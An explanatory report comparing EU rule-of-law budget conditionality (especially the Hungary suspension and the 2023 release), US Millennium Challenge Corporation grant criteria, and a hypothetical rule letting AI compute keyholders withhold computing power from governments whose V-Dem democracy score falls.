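# Outside democracy assessments as triggers for withholding resources: EU funds, US development grants and AI compute

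## What it means to let an outside assessment decide who gets a resource

An external trigger is a rule under which a finding made outside a country's own institutions leads a supplier to withhold a resource from that country's government. It is a form of conditionality, the broader practice of making supply depend on how the recipient behaves. So far the resource has mostly been money. The European Union withheld funds from Hungary under a December 2020 regulation that protects the EU budget against breaches of the rule of law. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency that makes large development grants, uses governance scores to help choose its partner countries. In principle, the same kind of rule could cut off a government's access to the computing power behind advanced AI if its democracy score collapsed.

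### Why look outside the country

Constitutions usually rely on domestic bodies such as courts, prosecutors, auditors and an election commission to notice abuses of power. This works while those bodies are independent. A government that captures them early can go on concentrating power with their approval, and nobody with official standing inside the country is left to object.

The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, uses the term for leaders who use an electoral mandate to pursue an illiberal agenda through constitutional and legal change. The leader wins a real election, then passes formally valid laws that remove the checks on executive power. Her main case is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party won 68 percent of the seats in parliament in 2010 with 53 percent of the vote. A single two-thirds vote of parliament was enough to amend the constitution, and his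 government rewrote it. The government also lowered the retirement age for judges, which opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies at once. It enlarged the constitutional court but also gave it more cases to hear, so that critics could not easily tell whether this was court packing or help for an overworked institution. Scheppele finds versions of the same pattern in Venezuela, Turkey, Russia, Poland and Ecuador. Fabio de Sa e Silva, in *Autocratic Legalism 2.0*, introduces later studies that set out to test the idea in Brazil, India and South Africa.

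By her account, capturing Hungary's constitutional court took three years, and in Russia and Venezuela a little more than a decade passed between the first such reforms and the end of any pretence of constitutional government. If those cases are any guide, an outside assessor would be most useful during the several years when domestic institutions no longer give warning and the damage is not yet obvious to everyone.

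Scheppele warns that foreign observers who check only whether elections take place and whether anything illegal has occurred may conclude that all is well. Legalistic autocrats borrow provisions that are tolerable in the countries they come from. American states draw electoral districts for partisan advantage, but the districts must be nearly equal in size. Germany lets district sizes vary by up to 15 percent either way, but its proportional list seats correct the overall result. A government that copies both practices without these safeguards can rig an election using rules that each have a respectable precedent. An assessor working down a checklist of provisions could therefore approve every item and miss their combined effect. Scheppele herself puts little faith in outsiders. She notes that Orbán foiled the European institutions' early attempts to stop him, and she proposes civic education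 that trains citizens to recognise the new danger signs. She was writing two years before the EU adopted its budget regulation.

### The parts of an external trigger

An external trigger has four parts. The assessor is the body that makes the finding. The measure is what the assessor examines and the form of its finding, which may be a number or a written judgment. The decision rule determines what outcome follows from the finding and who, if anyone, may make exceptions. The consequence is the withholding of the resource.

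A trigger also needs a way to restore the resource, because a government that can never get it back gains nothing by reforming. Democracies do sometimes recover. Scheppele noted in 2018 that Ecuador seemed to have avoided autocratic consolidation after President Rafael Correa failed to extend his term and allowed an election to go ahead. MCC's Board selected Ecuador for a new grant programme on December 17, 2025.

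The table sets out these parts for the European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092* (2020), the grant rules in MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), and an imagined rule on AI computing power. The imagined rule uses the Liberal Democracy Index from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. The index rates countries from 0 to 1, combining the quality of elections with limits on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. The rule also relies on compute keyholders, people or bodies whose consent is technically required before anyone can use a large AI computing cluster for a given purpose.

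| Part | EU budget regulation | MCC grants | Imagined V-Dem rule for AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | European Commission | Outside bodies that publish the 22 indicators | V-Dem |
| Measure | Written assessment of rule-of-law breaches that affect the EU budget | Scorecard of indicators, each with a pass mark | Liberal Democracy Index |
| Decision rule | Commission proposes, Council of member governments decides | Scorecard result, then the Board's judgment | Keyholders refuse once the index falls by a set amount |
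| Consequence | Suspended payments, no new commitments, and similar measures | No new grant programme | The government cannot run large AI jobs |
| Way back | Reassessment on request, and within a year at the latest | A new scorecard each year | The index stays above a set level for a set time |

"Outside" describes rather different relationships in the three cases. The Commission is part of a union that Hungary belongs to. MCC is an agency of a foreign government and takes its data from third parties. In the imagined AI compute case, V-Dem would supply a number and have no part in how others used it.

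The three cases also differ in how closely the fault relates to the resource. Under the EU regulation, a breach, however grave for democracy, counts only if it affects the EU budget, or seriously risks affecting it, "in a sufficiently direct way". The reasoning is that money is unsafe where no independent court or prosecutor can pursue its misuse. MCC's criteria rest on the connection between good government and growth, which is looser. A rule for compute would need its own argument, presumably that a government free of domestic checks could use AI to stay in power permanently.

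### How far the score settles the matter

In the most automatic design, a published score crosses a threshold and the consequence follows without anyone making a further decision. Neither the EU nor MCC works this way as a whole. The closest either comes is MCC's hard hurdle on personal freedom, an indicator that a country must pass whatever its other scores. MCC's Board will not consider a country below that minimum for a compact, the agency's main multi-year grant agreement. Scores can automatically exclude a country, but even very good ones don't guarantee its selection.

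Otherwise, MCC's Board considers, at a minimum, whether a country passes the scorecard. It also weighs other information, including trade, opportunities for American business, security concerns and how much money the agency has. The fiscal 2026 scorecards cover more than ninety countries, including some that US law bars from aid regardless of their scores, and the Board selected one country for a compact.

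The EU regulation leaves still more to judgment. It requires a "thorough qualitative assessment", for which the Commission should draw on court judgments, auditors' reports, anti-fraud investigations and the opinions of bodies such as the Venice Commission (the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers). The EU Justice Scoreboard, which compares national court systems, is also one of the sources. No source has a fixed weight, and no figure in any of them obliges the Commission to act.

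A designer who wants the trigger to withstand pressure will tend to make it automatic. The government then knows the threshold in advance and has nobody to lobby once the score is published, and the supplier avoids the accusation that it singled a country out. But an automatic rule would also penalise a country whose result worsened for reasons unrelated to its government's behaviour. MCC's *Suspension or Termination*, a page of guidance on countries already in the programme, lists several such reasons: a country may grow richer and be compared with a wealthier group, the median of its group may rise, an indicator's method may change, or better data may become available.

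Discretion can also make a trigger faster. Indicators lag behind events, so MCC reserves the right to act on a pattern of behaviour that the data do not yet show. But the same discretion allows its board to ignore such behaviour. Once trade and security interests influence the decision, a government that loses its grant can plausibly say that democracy had little to do with it, and a government that is useful enough may reasonably expect to keep its own. The imagined V-Dem rule is automatic in order to remove that kind of bargaining, but it would inherit every weakness of the index.

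### Refusing a new grant and cutting off an old one

MCC applies different standards to starting aid and stopping it. A country that wants its first compact must be assessed on the scorecard, but a country that already has one does not need to requalify every year. MCC regards a slight decline, or any of the statistical accidents just described, as unlikely to justify suspension. Under its *Policy on Suspension and Termination* (2013), the grounds are activities contrary to US national security interests, failure to keep to the grant agreement, or a pattern of actions inconsistent with the eligibility criteria. The chief executive may send a formal warning first, and the Board may later reinstate a country that has corrected the problem or shown enough commitment to correcting it.

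In June 2006 the Board suspended The Gambia's eligibility, and MCC cited both worse scores on the indicators and a pattern of policy actions. In Niger, after soldiers moved against the elected government in 2023, MCC paused new activity under an existing compact on August 24 and stopped preparing a regional transport compact. The Board suspended all assistance the following month, though the existing compact was due to close in January 2024 anyway. MCC did not need an index to establish that there had been a coup. A score is more useful to a supplier when a takeover is lawful and gradual, the kind Scheppele describes, because there is no clear date on which to act.

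Existing recipients get gentler treatment partly because other people have come to depend on the supply. MCC's policy requires it to consider the effect on beneficiaries. The EU regulation goes further, in that a government whose EU funds are suspended must normally still pay the programmes' final recipients, and it must report every three months on whether it is doing so.

Money tends to arrive in instalments, so a funder can cut off an existing recipient by not sending the next one. But a government that already has computer chips in its own building keeps them even if the supplier refuses to sell it more.

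### AI compute and its keyholders

Compute is the computing power that specialised chips provide for AI. Developers need it to train a model, a long calculation in which the system learns from data, and then to run the finished model for users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute attracts people who want to regulate AI. Data and trained models are easy to copy and hard to take back, whereas chips are physical objects that one party can keep from another. The largest systems also need thousands of chips, in data centres that use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report, defines a large-scale cluster as one with the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips, even if they are in different places. A rule limited to that scale would not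 affect ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022.

The case for restricting a government's access to AI comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought argues that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could replace these people and were loyal to one leader would remove that obstacle. A small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems could also use them to plan strategy, produce propaganda and look for weak points in constitutional safeguards. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many protections on the way to seizing power, and puts more hope in those that no one person can remove alone.

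A keyholder arrangement would be a protection of that sort. Sastry and colleagues describe a "start switch" for large computing jobs. The chips would begin work only after several parties had all approved the job with digital signatures. The closest precedent they offer is a nuclear weapon lock that takes more than one authorised person to open.

Having several keyholders makes capture harder. A government could threaten or bribe a single company, or pass a law to take its key, but if bodies in different countries must consent, such a law reaches only some of them. With five keyholders, a rule that all must consent lets one refusal stop a job. If only three must consent, the job goes ahead unless at least three refuse, so a trigger built on refusal would fail whenever three keyholders ignored it. Requiring unanimity makes the trigger stronger but also gives each keyholder a veto over everything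 else the cluster might do. Sastry and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a scheme meant to spread power could concentrate it in whoever is able to say no.

All of this remains a proposal. Sastry and colleagues call enforcement through the hardware "highly speculative" and think shared control of the switch may be justified only in extreme scenarios. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design for chips that could automatically block the training of certain risky models. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses gathering large clusters into monitored data centres under a regime that states might adopt.

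In the version that Sastry and colleagues sketch, keyholders would judge how dangerous a particular training run is, whereas a V-Dem trigger would have them judge the customer. Export controls on chips already work by customer, and Sastry and colleagues point out that these controls block harmless uses, such as scientific research, along with harmful ones.

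## How the EU suspends money over rule-of-law breaches

The European Union's rule-of-law regulation has applied since 1 January 2021, and in its first three years the EU used it to withhold money from one country, Hungary. The regulation covers only breaches linked to the EU budget. That requirement gave the EU a legal way around a national veto, but it also excluded many attacks on democracy.

### Breaches and their link to the budget

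The regulation defines the rule of law as a group of principles. Laws must come from a transparent and democratic process and be certain enough for people to rely on. The executive may not act arbitrarily, powers must be separate, independent courts must offer effective protection, and everyone is equal before the law. Article 3 lists conduct that may indicate a breach:

- endangering the independence of the judiciary
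- failing to prevent, correct or punish unlawful decisions by public authorities, depriving those authorities of the money or staff they need, or failing to keep out conflicts of interest
- limiting legal remedies, for instance by leaving court judgments unimplemented, or limiting the investigation and punishment of offences

Under Article 4, the breach must also concern at least one item on a list of matters relevant to EU money. The list covers the authorities that spend or audit the money. It covers prosecutors only where they deal with fraud, corruption or other breaches of EU law that involve the budget, and courts only where they review what the spenders, auditors and prosecutors do. It also includes penalties for fraud, the recovery of misspent funds, and cooperation with OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. The last item is "other situations or conduct of authorities" that are relevant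 to sound financial management, which Hungary later attacked as too vague.

The regulation may well apply if a government fills a court with loyalists and that court hears complaints from companies that lost EU-funded contracts, because nobody independent can then check who receives the money. It is hard to see how the regulation could apply to a court that hears only election disputes, although filling that court with loyalists may do more damage to democracy.

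The European Commission, the EU's executive, may use the regulation only if no other EU procedure would protect the budget more effectively.

### What the EU may withhold

Article 5 contains a closed list of measures, which depend on who manages the money. The Commission and national governments jointly manage most regional funding. For jointly managed programmes, the EU may refuse approval, suspend or reduce commitments (money reserved for later payments), reduce advances, or withhold payments. The Commission runs other programmes directly or through partner organisations. In these programmes, if the recipient is a public body, the EU may also end existing agreements, ban new ones and demand early repayment of loans guaranteed by the EU budget.

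The measure must be proportionate to the breach's actual or potential effect on the budget. It must also reflect the breach's nature, duration, gravity and scope, and should target the affected programmes as far as possible.

A government whose EU funds are suspended must normally keep paying the final recipients. Recipients who are not paid can report this through a Commission website, with proof that they first complained to the national authority. The Commission must then do its utmost to ensure that they receive the money. Hungary objected that a country could end up financing EU-designed programmes entirely from its own budget. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, answered that the duty to pay existed before any suspension and that the government must bear the cost.

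This protection is incomplete. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)17* (2024), a review of the regulation's first three years, acknowledges that a policy area may receive less than its full allocation while a suspension lasts. A town has a claim against its government only if it has a signed grant agreement, so a town that was hoping for the next grant has no claim.

### The procedure and its deadlines

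Article 6 sets a time limit for each step that follows the Commission's formal notification.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Commission notifies the government in writing of its facts and grounds | No deadline |
| The government replies and may offer remedial measures, the reforms it would undertake to answer the findings | One to three months, as the Commission decides |
| The Commission assesses the reply | About one month |
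| The Commission describes the measures it has in mind, and the government comments on them | One month |
| The Commission sends a proposal to the Council | One month after the government's comments |
| The Council decides | One month, or up to three in exceptional circumstances |

These time limits add up to five to nine months, the range the Commission itself gives. They start only when the Commission sends its notification, and the regulation does not limit how long the Commission may watch a country before then.

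The Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, decides by qualified majority, which normally means at least 15 of the 27 governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. It may amend the Commission's proposal by the same majority. The European Parliament receives information and may invite the Commission to discuss its findings, but it has no vote.

Under the regulation's preamble, a government that believes the Commission has treated it unfairly may ask for a discussion in the European Council, where the national leaders meet. The Council should not decide on the Commission's proposal until that discussion has taken place, and the process should normally take no more than three months from the proposal. The Court later pointed out that a preamble has no binding force and that Article 6 gives the leaders no role.

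### Why the EU did not rely on Article 7

The EU already had a procedure for governments that violate its basic values. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union covers democracy, equality and human rights as well as the rule of law. A third of the member states, the Parliament or the Commission can start the procedure by pointing to a clear risk of a serious breach. Before the EU can impose penalties, the European Council must unanimously find a serious and persistent breach. The Council can then suspend some of the country's rights under the treaties, including its vote.

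The accused government cannot vote on that finding, but a single ally can block it. Hungary had at least one likely ally in Poland, whose own government was in conflict with the EU over its courts. Poland intervened on Hungary's side when Hungary challenged the regulation.

The regulation rests on a different provision, Article 322 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Parliament and the Council adopt financial rules through ordinary legislation, without unanimity. The regulation therefore had to be a financial rule, but the Commission's original proposal was closer to an instrument for protecting the rule of law itself. After an opinion from its own lawyers, the Council pushed for amendments that turned the proposal into an instrument for protecting the budget and required breaches to have a sufficiently direct effect on it.

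Hungary argued that the regulation still amounted to an Article 7 procedure. It would let the EU judge the same conduct, but on the Commission's initiative alone and with a smaller majority. It would also cover breaches that were neither serious nor persistent.

### What the Court of Justice required

Hungary and Poland both asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation, and ten other member states intervened to defend it. EU leaders had indicated in December 2020 that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court had ruled, so the litigation also delayed its use. On 16 February 2022 the Court dismissed both Hungary's action (case C-156/21) and Poland's (*Poland v Parliament and Council*, case C-157/21).

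The Court agreed with Hungary that EU legislators may not create a second procedure with the same subject, aim and measures as Article 7 but easier conditions. But it upheld the regulation because it found that the regulation's purpose is to protect the EU budget, whereas Article 7 penalises a government to make it end a breach. This distinction places several limits on the Commission and the Council.

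The EU must show a genuine link between the breach and the effect on the budget. It can act before money has gone missing, but only if it shows that the harm is highly probable. The measure must be strictly proportionate to the effect on the budget, so a grave or long-running breach can justify a larger suspension only to the extent that its gravity or length increases that effect. The EU may target programmes unaffected by the breach only if action on the affected ones is impossible or inadequate. It must lift the measure once the budget is no longer at serious risk, even if the government is still breaching the rule of law.

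Hungary had also argued that the rule of law is an ideal no state fully achieves and is too vague to carry financial consequences. The Court replied that its case law had given the principles definite content. It added that the member states share the concept, since they accepted it as a condition of joining, and that they cannot set it aside after accession. National constitutions may apply the principles in different ways, but they must all achieve the same result.

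The Commission published guidelines two weeks later, on 2 March, as eucrim's *Commission Publishes Guidelines on Application of Conditionality Mechanism* reports. It notified Hungary in April, ten weeks after the judgment.

### Where outside assessments enter

The Commission has to weigh the findings of recognised outside bodies, but Hungary complained that the regulation did not tell governments which sources were admissible. The Court of Justice answered that no source has absolute evidential value or automatic legal effect. The Commission is responsible for checking that its information is relevant and its sources are reliable. It must tell the government what information it intends to use, and the government may dispute any of it. The EU courts can review the Commission's assessment if the government challenges the Council's eventual decision.

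A rule that suspended EU funds whenever a country's democracy index score fell below a set level would therefore conflict with the Court's reading of the regulation, no matter how good the index was.

In its 2024 review, the European Commission adds reports by non-governmental organisations and investigative journalists to the official sources it screens. It looks for several sources that support one another, and could not open a procedure based on a single press article, even from a reliable outlet. Members of the public can also submit complaints, but none of the nearly 300 received by January 2024 led to a procedure. The Commission found that they lacked sufficient evidence, and many concerned problems in the EU's internal market that involved no EU funding.

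### The case against Hungary

The case against Hungary concerned public contracts, conflicts of interest and the prosecution of corruption. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council implementing decision* (2022) draws much of its evidence from investigations by OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, and from EU audits covering two successive seven-year budget periods. For the second period, 2014 to 2020, the EU required larger financial corrections for irregular spending from Hungary than from any other member state. An unusually large share of tenders had only one bidder, and particular companies were winning a growing share of the market.

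The Commission also paid for a study by the Corruption Research Center Budapest, which analysed more than 270,000 Hungarian public contracts from 2005 to 2021. In 2005–2010, companies with political connections to the ruling party were 1.5 to 2.1 times more likely to win contracts than companies without them. In 2011–2021 they were 2.5 to 3 times more likely to win, and 3.3 to 4.4 times more likely for EU-funded contracts alone. Connected companies may have made better bids, but that would not readily explain why the gap widened. Hungary disputed the data and methods of the studies the Commission relied on.

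Another part of the case was that nobody could effectively challenge prosecutors before an independent court if they decided not to pursue alleged corruption that affected EU money. Hungary also had no comprehensive anti-corruption strategy, and it had not shown that the rules on public procurement and conflicts of interest applied to its public interest trusts, which are foundations that manage public assets.

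Hungary replied that irregularities from before 2021 could not count, because the regulation did not yet apply. The Commission answered that the problems were recurrent and had continued after that date. Hungary also pointed out that tenders with one bidder were less common for EU-funded contracts than for nationally funded ones, which it took as evidence that its controls on EU money worked. The Commission thought this proved little, because controls can be better in one area than another and still be poor in both.

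The dates below come mainly from *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506*, the legal act that imposed the suspension.

| Date | Days since notification | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | – | The Commission asks Hungary for information |
| 27 January 2022 | – | Hungary replies |
| 27 April 2022 | 0 | The Commission sends its formal notification |
| 27 June 2022 | 61 | Hungary rejects the findings |
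| 19 July 2022 | 83 | Hungary offers reforms for the first time |
| 20 July 2022 | 84 | The Commission describes the measures it intends to propose |
| 22 August 2022 | 117 | Hungary submits 17 remedial measures |
| 13 September 2022 | 139 | Hungary adds further commitments |
| 18 September 2022 | 144 | The Commission proposes suspending 65 percent of commitments in three programmes |
| 13 October 2022 | 169 | The Council extends its deadline by two months at Hungary's request |
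| 19 November 2022 | 206 | Deadline for the main steps in 13 of the 17 measures |
| 30 November 2022 | 217 | The Commission reports serious shortcomings in the reforms |
| 9 December 2022 | 226 | The Commission updates its assessment and keeps to 65 percent |
| 15 December 2022 | 232 | The Council suspends 55 percent |

The procedure took 232 days from notification to decision, and 386 days from the first request for information. It stayed within the legal limits, though the Council needed nearly all of its extended time. Hungary's late offer of reforms put pressure on the Commission, which had one month to assess 17 measures and draft a proposal. In its 2024 review, the Commission suggests that more flexibility over that deadline could help.

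### Hungary's promised reforms

The most ambitious of the 17 measures was a new Integrity Authority, which could instruct public bodies to suspend tenders and ask investigators to act. Hungary also promised to extend the asset declarations required of politicians and to let people challenge a prosecutor's decision to drop a corruption case. More technical measures included a database of contract awards, procurement training for small firms, and a commitment to cut the share of EU-funded tenders with a single bid to below 15 percent.

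The Hungarian parliament passed a series of laws between late September and early December, some of which the government had already revised after talks with the Commission. The Council examined the 13 measures with steps due in November and found eight satisfactory, but most of the important ones were among the other five. The Integrity Authority's members had weak protection against dismissal, and the Authority had no power of its own to check ministers' asset declarations. The law was also unclear on whether the Authority would keep its jurisdiction over a project after Hungary withdrew it from EU financing.

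The new route for challenging prosecutors had a similar weakness. The law did not clearly say what a prosecutor had to do after a judge overturned a decision to drop a case. If a complainant then tried to bring the case to trial, the court could stop it at a preliminary stage without hearing evidence. Hungary also extended the procurement and conflict-of-interest rules to the trusts but still allowed top officials to sit on their boards. From 1 November 2022, during the procedure, it restored an exception that let senior political executives take other paid posts, including on those boards.

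The Council, following the Commission, judged the reforms as a package, except for the one on trusts, which it assessed separately. It concluded that success on narrow technical points could not make up for defects in the measures on which the others depended. Eight of the 13 items were complete, which might have looked like a pass on a simple count. An assessor can weigh reforms as the Council did only if someone is allowed to judge which ones matter.

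### What the Council suspended, and why 55 percent

The Council suspended 55 percent of the commitments, about €6.3 billion for 2021–2027, in three programmes of cohesion policy, the EU's spending to reduce gaps between richer and poorer regions. The programmes covered the environment and energy efficiency, transport, and the development of towns and local areas. The Commission had chosen them because an estimated 85 to 90 percent of their money would pass through public procurement, where it had found the breaches. The Council also barred new commitments to public interest trusts, and to bodies they maintain, in programmes that the Commission runs directly or through partners.

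Suspending commitments was the mildest measure the Council thought would work. Hungary could still begin the programmes during the suspension, and could recover the full amount if it fixed the problems within two years. After that, the suspended money would start to lapse, year by year.

The percentage was an estimate of how much of the programmes' money was at risk. The Commission would have put the risk at 70 percent if Hungary had offered no reforms, but in September it took off five points for reforms that Hungary had promised and not yet enacted. In December the Commission saw no reason to go lower, but the Council lowered the figure, citing the number and significance of the reforms Hungary had carried out and the degree of its cooperation. At 65 percent the suspension would have been roughly €7.4 billion, about €1.1 billion more than the Council suspended.

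The Council gives little reasoning for the final figure. It calls 55 percent a "reasonable approximation" of the risk but gives no figure for any individual reform. It also finds that defects in the central measures jeopardised the effectiveness of the whole package, which is hard to reconcile with lowering the percentage for the other measures. The Court had said that a government's cooperation matters only as a guide to the size of the effect on the budget. The completed reforms may have reduced the risk by ten points, but the decision does not show how the Council arrived at that amount, and a government in a similar position could not have predicted it.

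### Attacks on democracy that cost the EU nothing

The main criticism of the regulation is that its required link to the EU budget excludes much of what makes a government undemocratic. A government can rig electoral districts, as Scheppele describes, or campaign against critical newspapers without misspending EU money. The Council based its decision on Hungary on problems with procurement, trusts and prosecutors, not on elections or the press. The Commission asked about judicial independence in its notification, but pursued the issue mainly through separate conditions on EU funding.

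Poland lost no money under this regulation, even though the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had ruled against it in 2019 over the independence of its Supreme Court. The Commission sent Poland and Hungary requests for information on the same day in November 2021. It then opened no procedure against Poland because it did not find reasonable grounds to think that all the regulation's conditions were met.

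The rule on lifting measures has the same effect. A government could, in principle, regain its funds by setting up honest procurement and effective anti-fraud prosecutions for EU money, while leaving the rest of its hold on power untouched.

The legal argument for the regulation's narrow scope is that a broader one would have been unlawful. Withholding EU money to punish attacks on democracy as such would serve the same purpose as Article 7 without the unanimous vote that Article 7 requires. Governments agreed to that safeguard in the treaties, and ordinary legislation cannot remove it. The Commission can pursue other breaches in court. It has brought proceedings, or begun the steps that lead to them, over Hungary's treatment of civil society organisations, academic freedom, media freedom and LGBTIQ people, but these proceedings do not automatically put EU money at stake.

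The reply is convincing as an account of EU law, but it does little to address the practical complaint, because a single ally can block the procedure with the right scope.

*Protection of the Rule of Law and ‘Competence Creep’ via the Budget* (Fisicaro, 2022) discusses the opposite objection, that the EU may use its budget to extend its powers into areas the treaties leave to national governments. Hungary argued in court that almost any national law at least indirectly affects some part of the EU budget, so a loose link would let the Commission examine nearly everything a government does. The Court's answer depended on the requirement that the link be direct and that the Commission prove it. If the EU relaxed that requirement to cover attacks on elections or the press, it would lose the argument on which the Court upheld the regulation.

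## How the EU released Hungary's money, 2023 to 2026

The December 2022 suspension was one of three freezes on EU money for Hungary, each with its own law and test for release. The European Commission unlocked about €10.2 billion in December 2023, while Viktor Orbán was still prime minister. Most of the rest stayed frozen until after April 2026, when Hungarians voted him out.

### Three freezes on overlapping money

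Besides the conditionality regulation, the EU used the Common Provisions Regulation, which sets shared financial rules for cohesion policy and several other funds in 2021–2027. A country must meet the regulation's enabling conditions before the EU pays out, and one of these is respect for the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission approved ten Hungarian programmes in 2022 but held back their money because of four failings under the Charter. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), the failings concerned judicial independence, academic freedom, the right to asylum and Hungary's "child protection law", which critics regard as an attack on sexual minorities.

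The third freeze applied to the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund, which pays governments for completing agreed reforms and investments, known as milestones. Before it could receive any regular payment, Hungary had to complete 27 "super milestones" on the courts and the protection of EU money.

| Instrument | Money held | Test for release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionality regulation | About €6.3 billion in three cohesion programmes, plus new commitments to public interest trusts | The breaches no longer put the EU budget at serious risk | Commission proposes, Council votes |
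| Enabling conditions of the Common Provisions Regulation | Almost all of about €22 billion in cohesion money | Hungary has put the required reforms in place and is applying them | Commission |
| Recovery fund milestones | About €10.4 billion | All 27 super milestones first, then the rest of the plan by 31 August 2026 | Commission assesses each payment request |

The freezes overlapped, so adding these amounts together would count some money twice. Money for a Hungarian railway, for example, could be subject to both the Charter condition and the 2022 suspension, and would stay frozen until both were lifted. The judicial reforms mattered most because, according to Telex's *Commission's 2023 decision to unfreeze billions for Hungary should be 'annulled'* (2026), they were a condition for nearly all the cohesion money and for the recovery fund, more than €30 billion in total.

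### The release before the Ukraine summit

To satisfy the Charter condition on judicial independence, Hungary had to make four changes:

- strengthen the National Judicial Council, the judges' own body that supervises the administration of the courts
- protect the judges of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, from political influence
- stop public authorities from challenging final judgments before the Constitutional Court
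- remove the obstacles that kept Hungarian judges from referring questions to the EU's Court of Justice

Hungary's justice minister announced a technical agreement with the Commission in April 2023, and two more rounds of amendments and clarifications followed. Hungary published the last piece of legislation in its official gazette on 13 December. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reports that the government wrote to the Commission early that afternoon, and that the Commission confirmed shortly after 17:30 that it considered the judicial condition met.

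EU leaders met the next day to decide whether to open accession negotiations with Ukraine. The decision had to be unanimous, and Orbán opposed the talks. He left the room during the vote, and the other leaders approved them.

The European Parliament sued the Commission in March 2024, alleging among other things that it had paid for Orbán's departure. *Hearing at the European Court of Justice begins* (Freund, 2025), by a member of the Parliament who helped start the lawsuit, asks whether the Commission used EU funds to buy Orbán's approval. The Parliament had no access to the correspondence between the Commission and Hungary from 11 to 13 December 2023, so it relied on circumstantial evidence. *CJEU Case C-225/24 / Opinion* (FRA, 2026), a case summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency, lists that evidence. Orbán had repeatedly linked funding for Ukraine to Hungary's frozen money, and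 a member of the Commission had made statements that the Parliament thought supported its case. The Commission did not have to finish its assessment before the summit, drafted the decision only in English, and paid Hungary on 27 December, when it does not normally work.

Orbán had described his method fairly openly in the summer of 2023, when someone at a gathering of his party's intellectuals asked how he would obtain the EU's money. He answered that an increase in the EU budget needed unanimity, after which "we only have to hold the bag for the money". His answer shows what he intended, but not that the Commission agreed to it.

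The Commission said it had made a legal assessment and that Hungary could have sued it for refusing to recognise completed reforms. At the hearing in October 2025, its lawyer argued that the conditions were not meant to prescribe every detail and turn the Commission into a "super-regulator". The Orbán government intervened on the Commission's side and said the Parliament was asking for much more than the Commission had demanded in 2022. The Parliament called the assessment rushed and incomplete, and said the Commission should have extended the deadline or refused.

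The Commission could assess the law in an afternoon because the two sides had been exchanging drafts for months and it knew what to expect. Hungary had good reason to deliver its law on the eve of a summit where it held a veto. The Commission's timing is harder to explain, since it could have taken longer and has given no public reason for finishing that evening.

### Advocate General Ćapeta's opinion

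On 12 February 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision in case C-225/24. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes to the judges how to decide a case. They often follow the proposal but are not bound by it.

She reasons that the Commission has discretion in deciding what conditions a country must meet to protect EU money, but that once it has set them, it has in principle no discretion over whether to insist on them. Nobody had challenged the conditions it set for Hungary in 2022, which required Hungary to have the amendments in place and already be applying them.

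Ćapeta allows some flexibility for unforeseeable events. The Commission may release money when a requirement is not fully met, but it must explain why the requirement is satisfied in substance and the EU's finances are no longer at risk. It must also consider later developments, and may refuse to pay if a new law undermines the promised reform. FRA quotes her as calling these "adjustments for reality", which a court can review only if the Commission gives its reasons.

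Ćapeta found that the Commission had allowed payment before the required reforms were in force or being applied, and had not explained why. The new arrangements for the National Judicial Council, for example, included a disputed nine-month preparatory period. The Commission replied that the period affected only management and organisation, and that the Council could already use its new powers over the office that runs the courts. Ćapeta also found that the Commission had not properly assessed the reforms to the Kúria, the appointment of Constitutional Court members as judges, or the removal of obstacles to references to the Court of Justice. At the hearing she had asked how the Commission could know in 2023 that the Kúria was distributing cases properly, when independent experts did not finish examining its system until summer 2024.

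The Commission had also known about a new Hungarian law on the protection of national sovereignty, which set up an office to investigate foreign influence. The Commission said it had no evidence that the law would weaken fundamental rights safeguards. Ćapeta objected that the decision contained no sign that anyone had considered the question.

Ćapeta disagreed with some of the Parliament's arguments. The Parliament had complained that the Kúria's president could stay in office indefinitely if Hungary's parliament never assembled the majority needed to choose a successor. She thought this too hypothetical, and noted that the Commission would have breached the EU's own protection of judges if it had demanded the president's removal. She also advised the Court to reject the claim of a bargain over Ukraine, because the Parliament had not sufficiently substantiated it.

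In Ćapeta's view, the Commission broke the rules, but no one has proved why. Her proposed duty to give reasons would make a political bargain harder to hide, because the Commission would have to publish a legal justification that could withstand a court challenge. The duty would not prevent a bargain if the reforms were arguably complete.

In August 2026, eucrim's *Case C-225/24*, an online record of the proceedings, listed the application and the Opinion but no judgment. If the Court annuls the decision, this would not necessarily lead to an immediate freeze or repayment of the money, according to Telex. In Daily News Hungary's *Orbán calls repayment 'absurd'*, Orbán rejects the idea of repayment and presents the case as punishment for Hungary's departure from the European elite's script.

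### What the Orbán government changed

In response to the freezes, the Orbán government passed laws that enlarged the powers of the National Judicial Council and made the changes to the Kúria presidency that the Commission had asked for. Whether these reforms worked depended on details that someone reading the laws quickly would miss.

Amnesty International Hungary (2023) examined a draft of the judicial package with other Hungarian organisations in February of that year. One required reform was to repeal a rule that let members of the Constitutional Court become judges at the Kúria. The draft repealed the rule but kept it in effect for years afterwards. Ćapeta later faulted the Commission's assessment partly over this route to the Kúria. The Commission therefore had a specific warning from Hungarian experts about ten months before it released the money.

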